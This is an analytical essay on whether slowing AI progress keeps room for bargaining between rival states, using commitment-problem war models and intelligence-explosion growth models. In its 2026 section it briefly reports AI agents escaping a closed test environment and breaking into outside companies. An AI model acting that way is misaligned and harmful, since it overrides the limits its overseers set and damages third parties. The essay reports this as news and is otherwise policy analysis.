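# Whether slowing AI progress keeps room for bargaining or only postpones a decisive advantage

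## The question and the terms it needs

Governments and companies can deliberately slow AI progress by limiting chips, training runs or the use of AI to build the next system. Most proposals to do so aim at safety, but the study of war and bargaining offers a separate argument. If AI is going to make one state much stronger than its rivals, a slower rise may let the states keep striking deals along the way, while a fast one might push them into war. Critics answer that AI able to improve itself would shift power suddenly, however slow the earlier progress was, so slowing down would only delay the shift.

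Two states, A and B, have armies of about equal strength. A has most of the advanced chips, and both governments expect it to be far ahead in AI within two years. This year they sign a deal in which A promises to leave a disputed stretch of sea as it is and B promises not to sabotage A's data centres. The deal suits both today, because each would lose more in a war than it could hope to gain. But B's leaders know when they sign that no court or police force can hold A to its word. They also know that in two years A may be able to take the sea with little loss, and may no longer need B's promise because B's saboteurs will no longer be able to get near the data centres.

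### Power shifts and broken promises

A *power shift* is a change in what each rival could expect to gain by fighting, and therefore in what it can demand in negotiation. The shift matters even if A never attacks, because A's ability to attack is enough to make B give way.

B's difficulty is a *commitment problem*, in which a bargain fails because the side that will be stronger later cannot bind itself to honour it. This can lead to war even though war is destructive and there is always some division of the spoils that both sides would prefer to fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) traces several apparently different causes of war to this difficulty and finds that each involves large, rapid shifts in power.

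B may then consider a *preventive attack*, an attack made now to avoid facing a stronger rival later. According to Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival has grown, and need not fear a future invasion. The two sides need not misjudge or hate each other either, since in Fearon's model each understands the other's motives perfectly. In his example, German leaders in 1914 worried about the growth of the Russian army and about what a stronger Russia would do in the Balkans. Russia might have liked to promise restraint there, but nobody could have enforced such a promise, and Fearon thinks it was not worth proposing. The fear made German leaders much more willing to risk a war, though it probably did not cause the war by itself.

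AI raises an extreme version of the problem, for which Nick Bostrom coined the term *decisive strategic advantage* in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom's definition, which Mateusz quotes in a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, covers any set of advantages, technological or otherwise, that would allow an actor "to achieve complete world domination". Among rival states, this means a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all the others and keep doing so. Delaney's *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* explains how this affects treaties. A state that breaks an agreement today loses trade and allies, so even a strong state has some reason to keep its agreements. A state with a decisive strategic advantage has no such reason, because nobody is left who can punish it, so whether it honors the agreements it signed earlier depends on its goodwill.

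The other term the debate needs is *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which are then even better at that work. The idea goes back to a 1965 argument by the mathematician I. J. Good, described in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026). Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

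Good's argument leaves out how long each round takes. His machine could design a better successor and still need ten years to do it. The process could also start before a machine surpasses people at everything. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, describing a spectrum. At one end, AI models write code for filtering training data, as they have for years. At the other, a model would build its successor with no human involved, and the successor would do the same.

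### From chips to capability, and from capability to power

A *jump* is a change in capability or power too fast for rivals to renegotiate while it happens. Whether slowing AI prevents one depends on two steps. Inputs such as chips, electricity and researchers produce capability, meaning what AI systems can do, and capability then produces military and economic power. A government that wants to slow AI mostly controls the inputs, which inspectors can count, but B's decision whether to attack depends on power.

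Recursive self-improvement could produce a jump in the first link. Suppose, for illustration, that a laboratory takes 12 months to build its next generation of AI, and that each generation halves the time needed to build the one after. The intervals are then 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and so on. Even without adding chips or researchers, the laboratory would finish every later generation before month 24.

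A *slowdown factor* of two means that AI takes twice as long to pass between any two levels of capability. The gaps become 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, and the pile-up comes at month 48. If rivals need six months to renegotiate, the unrestricted laboratory becomes too fast for them at its third generation and the slowed one at its fourth. Halving the speed therefore delays the pile-up by two years and adds one round of talks. Even a factor of ten would add only three rounds.

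This result depends entirely on the halving. If each generation is enough harder to build that it takes as long as the last, the gaps stay at 12 months, or 24 under the slowdown, and the rivals get twice as long to talk at every step while the restriction lasts. A rule could also act on the loop itself by requiring a waiting period before a new model may help build its successor. Amodei has proposed starting with 60 to 90 days. Such a wait would set a minimum gap between generations, whereas a uniform slowdown only lengthens every gap by the same factor.

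The second link can produce a jump even when capability grows smoothly. Suppose B's security rests on ten submarines carrying nuclear missiles, and A's AI gets steadily better at finding submarines. If A can find only nine, B can still destroy A's cities with the tenth. Once A can find all ten, B loses its secure deterrent, even though A's engineers would see only another ordinary improvement in the AI.

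Bargaining theory has an older example of small steps producing a large shift in power. Powell takes up a model of Fearon's in which two states negotiate over land that makes its owner stronger. As long as each small concession changes the odds of victory only a little, the states keep adjusting the border and never fight. Powell then adds a mountain pass that gives whoever holds it a sharp military advantage. Handing over the pass still moves the border only a small step, but it changes the odds a lot at once. If the change is large enough, the states fight rather than settle.

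People disagree about how likely AI is to give one state a decisive strategic advantage. Delaney names three ways very advanced AI could do so: the leading state outgrows the rest of the world economically, invents new weapons, or becomes able to destroy a rival's nuclear forces before they can retaliate. Outgrowing the world would take time, and everyone could watch it happen. The two military routes might be faster and harder to observe. Delaney estimates that a state that alone developed superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would have a more than 50% chance of then gaining a decisive advantage. A reader who had spent some time on the same question put the chance below 10%, arguing that hardly any of the weapons people imagine would reliably remove a rival's ability to strike back.

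The second link could also dampen a jump in the first. Mateusz points out that the United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to get the political outcome it wanted. Those wars aimed to change how a country was governed, which is harder than winning a dispute over a stretch of sea, so they are stronger evidence against world domination than against a large power shift. They still suggest that a sudden leap in what AI can do might affect armies and borders slowly, or only in part.

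Slow inputs therefore guarantee a slow power shift only if both links are smooth.

### What "slowing" can mean

Proposals called "slowing" differ in ways that matter for B. A *speed limit* slows the approach to higher capability without setting a maximum. A *ceiling* forbids capability above a stated level until some condition is met. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, illustrates the difference with a car driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Slowing from 90 to 50 km/h is a speed limit, and Häggström thinks this is no answer when nobody knows where the edge is, so the driver has to stop.

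*How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), a set of draft proposals for American regulation, includes both kinds. A temporary pause on improving the most capable models is a ceiling at today's level. Two other proposals are speed limits. One would let companies automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier, and the other would require them to use most of their computing power to serve customers. The last proposal, a cap on the risk a company may impose on the world each month, works more like a ceiling, because a company that cannot show its next system is safe enough has to wait.

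Under a speed limit, A will still be far ahead of B one day, and B has to hope that the lead grows gradually. A ceiling prevents A from getting that far ahead for as long as it holds, but B must believe that it will hold and that A is not preparing to break it as soon as B relaxes.

It also matters who slows. If A slows alone, the power shift that B fears gets smaller, and B has less reason to attack. Fearon notes that a rising state can gain from limiting its own new strength for this reason. But if A slows too much, B becomes the state everyone expects to lead, and the commitment problem is reversed, with A now fearing B's future power. Fear of that outcome dominates the American debate, where the rival is China. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply that an American slowdown would slow China as well, since Chinese companies learn from the outputs of American models and could steal only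 what American companies had built. But Lifland's later piece argues that making the risks of AI very small would take many years of slowing, far longer than the American lead, so an international agreement is probably necessary.

### The two positions

The case for slowing as a way to keep bargaining possible requires each year's terms to be better for both A and B than a war that year, but it doesn't require one permanent treaty. Because war is destructive, there is always a range of such terms, and bargaining fails only when power shifts further in one step than that range allows. If the same total shift is spread over enough steps, B can accept slightly worse terms each time without ever preferring to fight, even if it ends up much weaker than A. A also has a reason to agree to slow down, since it would rather gain its advantage later than be attacked before it does. Slowing also gives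 B time to catch up or build defences, either of which would make the final gap smaller.

On the opposing view, all of this describes only the period before the jump, which was never the dangerous part. The speed of inputs determines when AI can improve itself or find the last submarine, but not how fast things move after that. B can see the jump coming at any speed, and it knows that a rival with a decisive strategic advantage can cancel every earlier concession, so talks before the jump are worth little to it. Delay might even make the jump larger, because chips and ideas that go unused under a restriction accumulate into an *overhang*, which speeds progress when the restriction ends. B would have more years to consider a preventive attack, and it would still have the same reason for one at the end.

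### Why the question became practical in 2026

Until 2026, this was mostly a debate among researchers. That summer, the companies building the most capable AI began to ask for the means to slow down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that in June Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism and disclosed that its model was writing more than 80% of the company's code. It also reports that in July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a closed test environment and broken into at least two outside companies.

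The open letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) appeared a week after that disclosure. It asks the US government to support international work on the technical methods and rules that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. An early version was signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, including Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Willison (2026) counted 1,324 signatories by 2 August. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories wanted the option to slow down but were not yet asking any company to do so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told reporters the same week that he had discussed with White House officials the need to pace AI. In September, Amodei called for slowing now in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), but still rejected a pause.

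The reasons in the letter concern control and oversight, because AI research may soon move faster than people can follow. The letter does not discuss war between states, and it mentions countries only as being under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. Some signatories do expect a jump. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the point at which AI builds better AI to "a runaway nuclear chain reaction" and gave this as the reason to go slower. Critics of slowing have a similar picture in mind.

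## Bargaining models: when a slower power shift keeps agreement possible

Powell's article on commitment problems gives an exact condition for when a power shift makes bargaining fail. Suppose states A and B divide a stream of benefits, such as the fish, gas and shipping routes of the disputed sea, and each year's benefits are worth 1. Either state can start a war at any time. The winner takes all the benefits from then on, but the war destroys a share d of them every year. Both states have a *discount factor*, δ, which is the weight they give to next year's benefits relative to this year's. At δ = 0.96, a benefit one year away counts for 4 percent less than the same benefit today, and the endless stream is worth 1/(1 − δ), or 25 years' benefits.

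Let p be A's chance of winning a war this year and p′ its chance next year, after its AI has improved. Deriving the condition then takes four steps.

1. If B fights now, it wins with probability 1 − p and keeps whatever the war leaves. Fighting is worth (1 − p)(1 − d)/(1 − δ) to B.
2. If B waits, A can fight next year, and that will be worth p′(1 − d)/(1 − δ) to A. A will never settle for less once next year comes, so any promise to do so is worthless today.
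3. The most A can credibly offer B is therefore all of this year's benefits, plus whatever is left from next year on after A has taken the amount in step 2.
4. B fights if step 1 gives it more than step 3.

Written out and simplified, B fights when

δp′ − p > d/(1 − d).

If both states care about next year almost as much as this year, δ is close to 1 and the condition becomes (p′ − p)(1 − d) > d. The left side is the rise in A's chance of winning, multiplied by the share of the benefits that survives a war. The right side is the share that the two states together save by not fighting. When the left side is larger, A can't offer B enough to make it wait, even if A gives up everything it can this year.

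The threshold depends heavily on how destructive war is. If war destroys a tenth of the benefits, a rise of more than 11 percentage points in one year is enough to cause war. If it destroys a fifth, the rise must exceed 25 points, and if it destroys two fifths, 67 points. If it destroys half or more, no shift in power can exceed the threshold, which is one reason the prospect of nuclear retaliation matters so much to the argument.

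### Why small steps are not enough

Powell's condition compares one year with the next, so a large shift in power can pass the test if it is spread over enough years. A rise of 60 points in one year fails, but a rise of 5 points a year for twelve years passes every time. *Preventive War as a Result of Long-Term Shifts in Power* (Krainin 2015) lets the shift play out over any number of periods and shows that slow shifts can also cause war if they last long enough.

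The reasoning extends Powell's. Suppose A gives B everything for k years. From year k onwards, A will still insist on what it could then win by fighting. B can therefore never get more from peace than the whole stream minus A's war value in year k, discounted back to today. Peace fails if, for any year k,

(1 − p₀)(1 − d) + δᵏpₖ(1 − d) > 1,

where p₀ is A's chance of winning today, pₖ is its chance in year k, and 1 stands for everything at stake. In words, B's war value now plus A's discounted future war value comes to more than the whole pie, so no division can satisfy both.

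With Krainin's numbers, A starts with a one-in-three chance of winning, the discount factor is 0.96, and war destroys a fifth of the benefits. The table compares the most B could get from peace with what B expects to get from fighting now, both as shares of everything at stake.

| Rise in A's chance of winning | δ | d | B's best peace | B's war value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 to 0.62 in 1 year | 0.96 | 0.2 | 52.4% | 53.3% | War |
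| 1/3 to 0.62 over 10 years | 0.96 | 0.2 | 67.0% | 53.3% | Peace possible |
| 9.2% a year for 12 years, to 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.2 | 53.0% | 53.3% | War |
| 1/3 to 0.95 over 6 years | 0.96 | 0.2 | 40.5% | 53.3% | War |
| 1/3 to 0.95 over 12 years | 0.96 | 0.2 | 53.4% | 53.3% | Peace possible |
| 1/3 to 0.95 over 12 years | 0.99 | 0.2 | 32.6% | 53.3% | War |
| 1/3 to 0.95 over 49 years | 0.99 | 0.2 | 53.6% | 53.3% | Peace possible |
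| 1/3 to 0.95 in 1 year | 0.96 | 0.4 | 45.3% | 40.0% | Peace possible |

The first two rows support slowing, because the same shift that forces war when it takes one year leaves room for a deal when it takes ten. In the third row, A's chance grows each year by a little over 9 percent of its current level. The largest yearly step is about 8 points, which is far too small to cause war by Powell's test, but twelve consecutive yearly steps are together enough to cause it.

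The rows for a rise to 0.95, which is close to a decisive strategic advantage, are new calculations from Krainin's condition, not Krainin's own figures. A steady rise has to take at least about 12 years for peace to be possible, or about 49 years with a discount factor of 0.99. If war destroys two fifths of the benefits, the condition never rules out peace, however fast the rise.

Suppose AI would carry A from 1/3 to 0.95 in three years. Slowing progress by a factor of two stretches this to six years, and the condition still holds. A factor of four is just enough to avoid it if both governments discount the future at 4 percent a year, but at 1 percent they need a factor of more than 16. A modest slowdown might therefore bring no benefit by this test, even though it doubles the time for talks.

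More frequent talks cannot replace more years. If A and B met every month, power would shift very little between meetings, but B's value from fighting today and A's value from fighting in year k would not change. B benefits from the number of years in which it can enjoy good terms before A becomes strong, and from the low weight that both states give to the distant future.

This also explains why patience makes agreement harder here, although it usually helps cooperation. A patient B cares more about its later weakness, so good terms in the next few years do less to make up for it.

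### Stretching a shift and postponing a jump

Krainin's second result is that a power shift may cause war only after some delay, which bears directly on the critics' case. Suppose A's chance of winning will stay at 1/3 for twenty years and then leap to 0.95 within a year. With δ = 0.96 and d = 0.2, the leap is too far off to rule out peace today. But the condition that rules out peace is met eleven years before the leap and continues to hold as the leap approaches. Both states could benefit from peace for most of the twenty years, and B would still attack at some point before the leap. B's past gains from peace don't deter it, because it keeps them even if it fights.

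If a slowdown moves the jump to year 40, war still comes, twenty years later. A steady rise over twelve years avoids war because at every point the remaining shift is small enough and far enough away for A to compensate B. In this model, slowing prevents war only if it makes the shift itself more gradual, while adding years before a jump just postpones the war. Postponement may still be very valuable, particularly if something else changes in the meantime, but it is not what supporters of the bargaining argument have in mind.

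### Why peace is possible but not certain

Passing Krainin's test means only that some peaceful division exists. The test assumes that A can hand over everything in dispute every year until the shift is complete. In the twelve-year case, A would have to hand over almost everything, even though it already has a one-in-three chance of winning the whole prize. Any government would find this hard to defend at home. If A could concede at most two thirds of the benefits each year, which matches B's chance of winning at the start, the rise would have to take about 29 years to pass the test.

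War can still start for other reasons when power shifts slowly. One is the advantage of striking first, which Fearon's 1995 article illustrates with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but prefers peace to a gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise to leave the other alone. Repeating the encounter doesn't help, because a gunslinger who is shot may not survive to retaliate.

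Powell shows that a first-strike advantage is also a shift in power. If B talks instead of attacking, it gives A the chance to strike first, so A becomes stronger in the time it takes to talk. If striking first rather than being struck first raises a state's chance of winning by more than d/(1 − d), no agreement between patient states is safe. With d = 0.2, that threshold is again 25 percentage points. If AI produced weapons that gave such an advantage, states would be tempted to strike first in every crisis, however many years the weapons had taken to develop.

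Powell also describes a cause of war that becomes stronger with time. As long as a threat lasts, a state has to keep paying for the forces that deter an attack. If the total is larger than the expected cost of removing the threat by force, the state may prefer to fight even though deterrence works. A long slowdown might add to this motive if B has to guard its submarines, harden its networks and watch A's laboratories for decades. The size of the effect depends on whether an agreement lets B spend less.

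### Smooth and sudden changes in power

In the models so far, A grows stronger whatever B does. *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (Fearon 1996) presents the model of land and military strength to which Powell later added the mountain pass. In each period, one state demands a division of territory, and the other accepts or goes to war.

The states avoid war while power changes smoothly because there is always some demand, possibly a tiny one, that leaves the weaker state exactly as well off accepting as fighting. The stronger state makes that demand and no more, because it would lose more from a war than it could gain. It makes another such demand each period, a pattern known as "salami tactics".

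In this model, B can prefer agreement to war every year and still lose all its territory. In the simplest case, where a state's chance of winning equals its share of the land, A takes an additional c(1 − δ)² of the land each year, where c is B's cost of war measured in years of benefits from the whole territory. If a war would cost B five years' benefits and δ is 0.96, A takes 0.8 percent of the land each year. If B starts with half the territory, it disappears after 63 years without a war.

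Whether it loses everything depends on how strongly territory affects the odds of winning a war. If small gains in territory produce large gains in strength, which Fearon calls offense dominance, the state that starts ahead takes almost everything over time. If they produce only small gains in strength, the two states end up near an equal division. Slow bargaining over AI would look more like the first case if a lead in AI mostly helped its owner extend that lead.

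Patience protects B in Fearon's model, though it made war more likely in Krainin's. At δ = 0.99, the slice B concedes each year shrinks to a twentieth of a percent, because B cares more about how each concession will weaken it later. B can limit the shift this way because A gains power only when B concedes. With AI, A's companies can keep improving their models whether B agrees or not. Fearon's more hopeful result applies to things that B controls, such as access to a mineral or a chip factory that A needs.

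Even where B has this control, the result fails if power changes suddenly, as it does at the mountain pass. Fearon's own example is a river halfway between two capitals, where an army that crosses it can quickly conquer the other side.

In Fearon's model, a sudden change in power of any size can cause war if the states are patient enough, so even control of a common feature like a river or mountain could lead to war. Powell traces this result to an assumption about the losses from war. Fearon treats them as a one-time loss, which becomes trivial when a state cares about a very long future. If war instead destroys a share d of the benefits in every later year, the sudden change has to be at least d/(1 − d), the same 25 points when d is 0.2. Powell thinks changes that large are much less plausible for rivers and ridges. Evidence that AI will shift power suddenly is therefore not enough to show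 that bargaining would fail. The shift must also be large relative to what war would destroy.

### Why A might limit its own power

A could avoid the problem by agreeing to become less powerful than it otherwise would. Chadefaux (2011), in *Bargaining over power*, asks why rising states don't always do this, given that a preventive war would hurt them too. In earlier models, states could bargain over territory or money, but their future strength was treated as given. Chadefaux lets them also bargain over the military resources that would decide a war in the next period. In the basic version of this model, war never happens, however large or fast the coming shift would have been. A gives up enough of those resources today that it won't be able to demand too much tomorrow, so B doesn't have to trust A's word.

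For AI, this means that A can reassure B without slowing AI progress, if it can hand over or destroy the right capabilities. A slowdown is therefore one example of a larger class of deals. But Chadefaux finds several conditions under which such deals fail, and AI seems to meet most of them.

A state can't give up some capabilities, such as knowledge, training and experience. Chadefaux considers this less serious than it looks, because these assets mostly matter in combination with material ones. An army with excellent morale but no weapons poses little threat, so limits on weapons can still bring total strength down to the agreed level. The same argument favours limits on chips, since researchers with good ideas still need computers to run them. The argument weakens as better algorithms let a laboratory do the same work with fewer chips.

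Other capabilities can't be divided into small enough pieces. For example, a state either has its first nuclear weapon or it doesn't. If the rising state gives up too little, the declining state still attacks, and if it gives up too much, it becomes the state that has to worry about the future. A model that can find all of B's submarines might be this kind of capability.

The most important problem for AI is that the same resource can produce both wealth and military power. Battleships are of little use in peacetime, so a state that gives them up loses only military strength. Chips used to train military systems can also be used to design drugs, write software and run companies. Chadefaux gives the example of China, which might not accept slower economic growth simply to reassure its neighbours.

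Once wealth and power overlap, it matters whether the two states are equally patient. A patient A would make large concessions now because it expects to win the benefits back when it is stronger. An impatient A wants the benefits today, so it offers too little, and a patient B fights because it foresees a long period of weakness. Chadefaux suggests that leaders of autocracies may be more patient than leaders of democracies, so the riskiest pair would be a rising democracy and a declining autocracy. The United States and China would fit that description if the United States keeps its lead in AI. But Chadefaux also warns that nobody can directly observe how patient a government is, so this is an untested hypothesis.

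Third parties make agreement harder because when A limits its strength to satisfy B, it also becomes weaker against C, which can then demand more. A loses more by reassuring B with each additional rival, until it may prefer to fight B. Chadefaux's model of this is deliberately simple and leaves out alliances, which might reduce the problem. A could also seek a deal that limits C as well, but more governments would have to agree to it.

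Domestic politics is the last obstacle on Chadefaux's list. Japan's prime minister Hamaguchi was the target of an assassination attempt in 1930, after he signed a naval agreement that the army and many right-wing politicians saw as treason. Leaders also change, so B may trust A's current government to keep its limits but fear that the next one will rebuild. This matters a great deal for a slowdown that has to last 12 or 49 years.

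### Hidden build-ups

*Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014) questions whether economic growth alone often causes dangerous power shifts, arguing that most large and rapid shifts come from a government's decision to invest in military power. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, illustrates this with Japan and West Germany in the 1980s. Both economies grew quickly relative to the American one, but neither country turned its wealth into a powerful military or nuclear weapons, and the United States never treated their growth as a security threat. Iran was not catching up economically, yet a decision to build nuclear weapons would have transformed its position.

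Military investments take time to produce results, which gives a rival a chance to respond. If B can see A start a programme and can attack before it is finished, A gains nothing by starting. A holds back, so B has no reason to attack. Debs and Monteiro show that peace prevails when investment is perfectly visible, even if the potential shift is large and fast.

War becomes possible when A can hide what it is doing. A may then be tempted to finish its programme in secret, before B can stop it. B knows this, so it may attack on mere suspicion, even when A has no programme. Kocher describes the American invasion of Iraq in 2003 as a case of this kind, since Iraq turned out not to have the nuclear programme that the Bush administration believed in. A comment below Kocher's article quotes David Lake's objection that there was hardly any uncertainty, because practically everyone in the administration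 was convinced that Iraq was developing nuclear weapons. This is a strong objection to the claim that American leaders felt unsure, but a weaker one to the broader point that they could be so badly wrong only because they couldn't see what Iraq was doing.

On this theory, slowing helps if it lengthens the time between the start of a visible programme and the point when it produces an advantage. It helps much less, and may do harm, if the agreement restricts only the work B can see while A continues the work B can't see. Inspectors can count large data centres more easily than they can detect a better training method, so much of the benefit will depend on how well verification works.

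Deterrence might also work less well for AI than for a nuclear programme. A bomb factory has little value beyond military power, so the threat of attack can make it pointless to build one. A data centre earns money even if it has no military use. A government might therefore let its companies build data centres despite a threat that would have stopped a weapons programme, and B would have to decide whether commercial progress was a reason for war. AI thus falls somewhere between the deliberate investments in Debs and Monteiro's model and the background growth in the older models.

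### What the models assume

These calculations treat each state as a single actor with one set of interests. But a promise by A has to bind its companies as well as its government, and those companies may lose money by keeping it. Powell also describes two states that would stay at peace if each were a single actor, but go to war because power is shifting between factions inside one of them. The factions can't commit to how they will share the country's wealth later, so one may prefer a foreign war to a peace that leaves it weaker at home. Slowing the power shift between A and B doesn't address this problem if AI also changes who holds power within A.

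Another assumption is that both states know how power will shift. Fearon's 1995 article shows that two governments can disagree widely even about their present strength. Before their war in 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain of beating Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave Japan about a 50 percent chance of winning if it attacked at once. Japan had better intelligence and knew how much its army had improved, but it couldn't prove this to Russia without revealing its plans. AI laboratories also have good reasons to keep their best systems secret, and their governments may not understand what those systems can do.

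War can be less likely when states cannot foresee how power will shift. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that states have started preventive wars before. It doubts that they would do so over superintelligence, because policymakers have no experience of such a system and may dismiss it as science fiction, and because destroying a rival's AI programme might not be feasible. *Peaceful Uncertainty* finds in a formal model that when states have to estimate future power shifts from past and present strength, commitment problems still cause some wars, but fewer than the standard models predict.

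Suppose B thinks there is some chance that A will leap from 1/3 to 0.95 next year, and that otherwise nothing will change. Under Powell's condition, with δ = 0.96 and d = 0.2, peace remains possible as long as B puts that chance at 44 percent or less. Delaney's estimate of the chance that superintelligence would bring a decisive advantage, more than 50 percent, and the reader's, less than 10 percent, fall on opposite sides of that threshold. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States could convince rivals that it wouldn't abuse such an advantage, reaches a similar view. If rivals are very confident that the advantage is coming and that America would use it against them, reassurance would take great policy effort and technical breakthroughs, but if they are unsure, much weaker reassurance may be enough to keep them from attacking.

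Added time could remove this protection. As AI improves slowly and in public view, B may learn that the shift is real and no longer be willing to wait. Powell gives the example of Britain in the 1930s, which made concessions while it was unsure what Hitler wanted and became more willing to fight as it grew confident that no acceptable concession would satisfy him. B may instead learn that AI matters less for war than it feared.

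Finally, the models hold fixed what A and B are fighting over and how strong A will become. If AI makes the economy grow, later benefits are larger, so the future counts for more. If the disputed benefits grow by 3 percent a year, the rise from 1/3 to 0.95 has to take about 44 years instead of 12. As growth approaches 4.2 percent, the rate that cancels out the 4 percent discount, the required time increases without limit. This calculation assumes that leaders value each extra unit of wealth equally, though they may value it less as they get richer. It still suggests that the faster AI makes the disputed benefits grow, the less a slower shift in power can do to keep agreement possible.

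The fixed end point has the opposite effect and makes slowing look less useful than it may be. In the table, A always reaches the same strength eventually. If the extra years let B build defences or catch up, so that A's chance of winning never rose above 0.58, the condition would not hold at any speed.

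## Growth models and measurements: whether AI-run research makes a jump

Krainin's condition separates a power shift that takes a dozen years from one that takes a year or two. Which kind AI will produce depends largely on what happens once AI systems do most AI research. Better systems speed up research, but each further improvement is harder to find than the last. A simple growth model shows which effect is stronger and how much a slowdown changes the outcome.

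### The feedback loop and its threshold

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, explains the loop with a small example. A fixed stock of chips runs one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so after two months the same chips can run two researchers. If the second doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the third takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months, and progress slows. But if each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the one before, the second takes a month and a half, the third takes less time, and within eight months the number of doublings grows without limit.

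Progress can keep accelerating even as research gets harder, because each doubling of AI software efficiency also doubles the number of AI researchers. It accelerates if each doubling takes less than twice the work of the last, and fades if it takes more. Eth and Davidson measure this with *returns to research (r)*, the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Progress accelerates when r is above 1 and fades when it is below 1. At exactly 1, efficiency grows at a constant exponential rate.

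The time to runaway growth follows from this definition. Let S be software efficiency and C cumulative research effort.

1. By the definition of r, S is proportional to Cʳ.
2. Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, the effort it adds each year is proportional to S, and therefore to Cʳ.
3. The growth rate of cumulative effort is the effort added each year divided by C, so it is proportional to Cʳ⁻¹. When r is above 1, this rate rises as C grows.

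Adding up the time that all further effort takes gives a finite total:

T = 1 / ((r − 1)g),

where g is the growth rate of cumulative effort at the start. With r = 1.2 and g = 0.7 a year, a rate at which cumulative effort doubles in about a year, T is about 7 years. If a restriction cuts g sixfold, T becomes about 43 years. The wait is six times longer, and the runaway still comes at the end of it.

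| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to runaway at g = 0.7 | Time to runaway with g cut sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer | never | never |
| 1 | the same | never | never |
| 1.05 | 3% shorter | 29 years | 171 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 7 years | 43 years |
| 1.5 | 21% shorter | 2.9 years | 17 years |
| 2 | 29% shorter | 1.4 years | 8.6 years |

In this model, software improves as fast one year before the runaway in the slowed world as in the unrestricted one, so the critics of slowing are right in that respect. At r = 1.2, software doubles about every six weeks at that point in both worlds.

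### Where the idealisation breaks

But the slowed world reaches that last year with far better software. Suppose two rivals need six months to renegotiate each time software efficiency doubles. At r = 1.2 and g = 0.7, the first doubling takes about nine months, and the rivals can keep up until the fifth, which takes less than six. With a sixfold slowdown, they can keep up until the 21st. The restriction therefore adds about 16 rounds of talks. In the earlier example, where each of the laboratory's generations took half as long as the last, a tenfold slowdown added only three.

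Slowing progress by a factor of F adds r/(r − 1) × log₂F doublings before progress becomes too fast for the rivals. The closer r is to 1, the more doublings a slowdown adds. At r = 2, a sixfold slowdown adds only about five doublings.

These extra doublings matter because software can't improve forever. Eth and Davidson expect r to fall as software nears the physical limit of what a fixed stock of chips can do, and r would be zero at that limit. Nobody knows where the limit is. In the slowed example, software would have to become about a million times more efficient before the rivals fell behind. If software can improve only a thousandfold before r drops below 1, the rivals never fall behind, because even the fastest doubling takes about 19 months under the restriction, compared with three months without it. The conclusion that slowing only moves the date therefore depends on software having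 a great deal of room to improve.

Eth and Davidson see no good reason to expect the limit to be just above the first AI systems that can do all of AI research. They point out that humans are probably just the first beings on Earth intelligent enough to do science, not the most intelligent beings possible.

The formula also assumes that g stays six times lower throughout. A restriction might instead slow human researchers but stop working once AI takes over the research, or its effect might end when the agreement does. A rule could also limit the pace of progress directly. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies avoid building systems that would push software progress beyond some multiple of its recent pace, for example five, unless they have taken specific precautions. Runaway progress can't happen while such a limit holds, whatever the value of r.

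The starting rate is uncertain as well. Eth and Davidson estimate that software efficiency now doubles about every six months, and guess that the doubling time could drop to a month or two when AI takes over the research, because a company could then run the equivalent of millions of researchers. If the first doubling takes a month and r is 1.2, the runaway comes after about nine months, or about four and a half years with a sixfold slowdown. Delaying the runaway to twelve years would take about a sixteenfold slowdown.

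Progress that eventually fades could also be too fast for B. If the first doubling takes one month and r = 0.7, the next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. Software becomes about 30 times more efficient in ten months and improves more slowly after that. If rivals need six months to renegotiate, this counts as a jump even though r never exceeds 1.

### Estimating returns to research

Because r describes how research effort turns into better software, researchers can estimate it from years when people did the research. They divide the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Across many kinds of algorithms, the median efficiency gain on large problems was 28 percent a year. Eth and Davidson divide this by the growth rate of American programming jobs and computer science degrees, about 7 percent a year, to get an r of about 4. They put little trust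 in this figure because those jobs and degrees are a poor measure of the effort that went into the algorithms.

The estimate they consider most relevant comes from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. It covers image recognition and measures effort by the number of researchers in the field.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
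| Image recognition | 1.4 (likely range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning (use of training data) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Language models matter most here, but Eth and Davidson had only a preliminary Epoch analysis of them, which suggested an r at least as high as for image recognition. They adjust for two things these figures leave out. First, developers improve models after the main training run, for instance by fine-tuning them or giving them tools, and these gains multiply those from better training. Second, new abilities count for more than doing old tasks with less compute. Each adjustment might double r, and their best guess becomes roughly 1 to 4.

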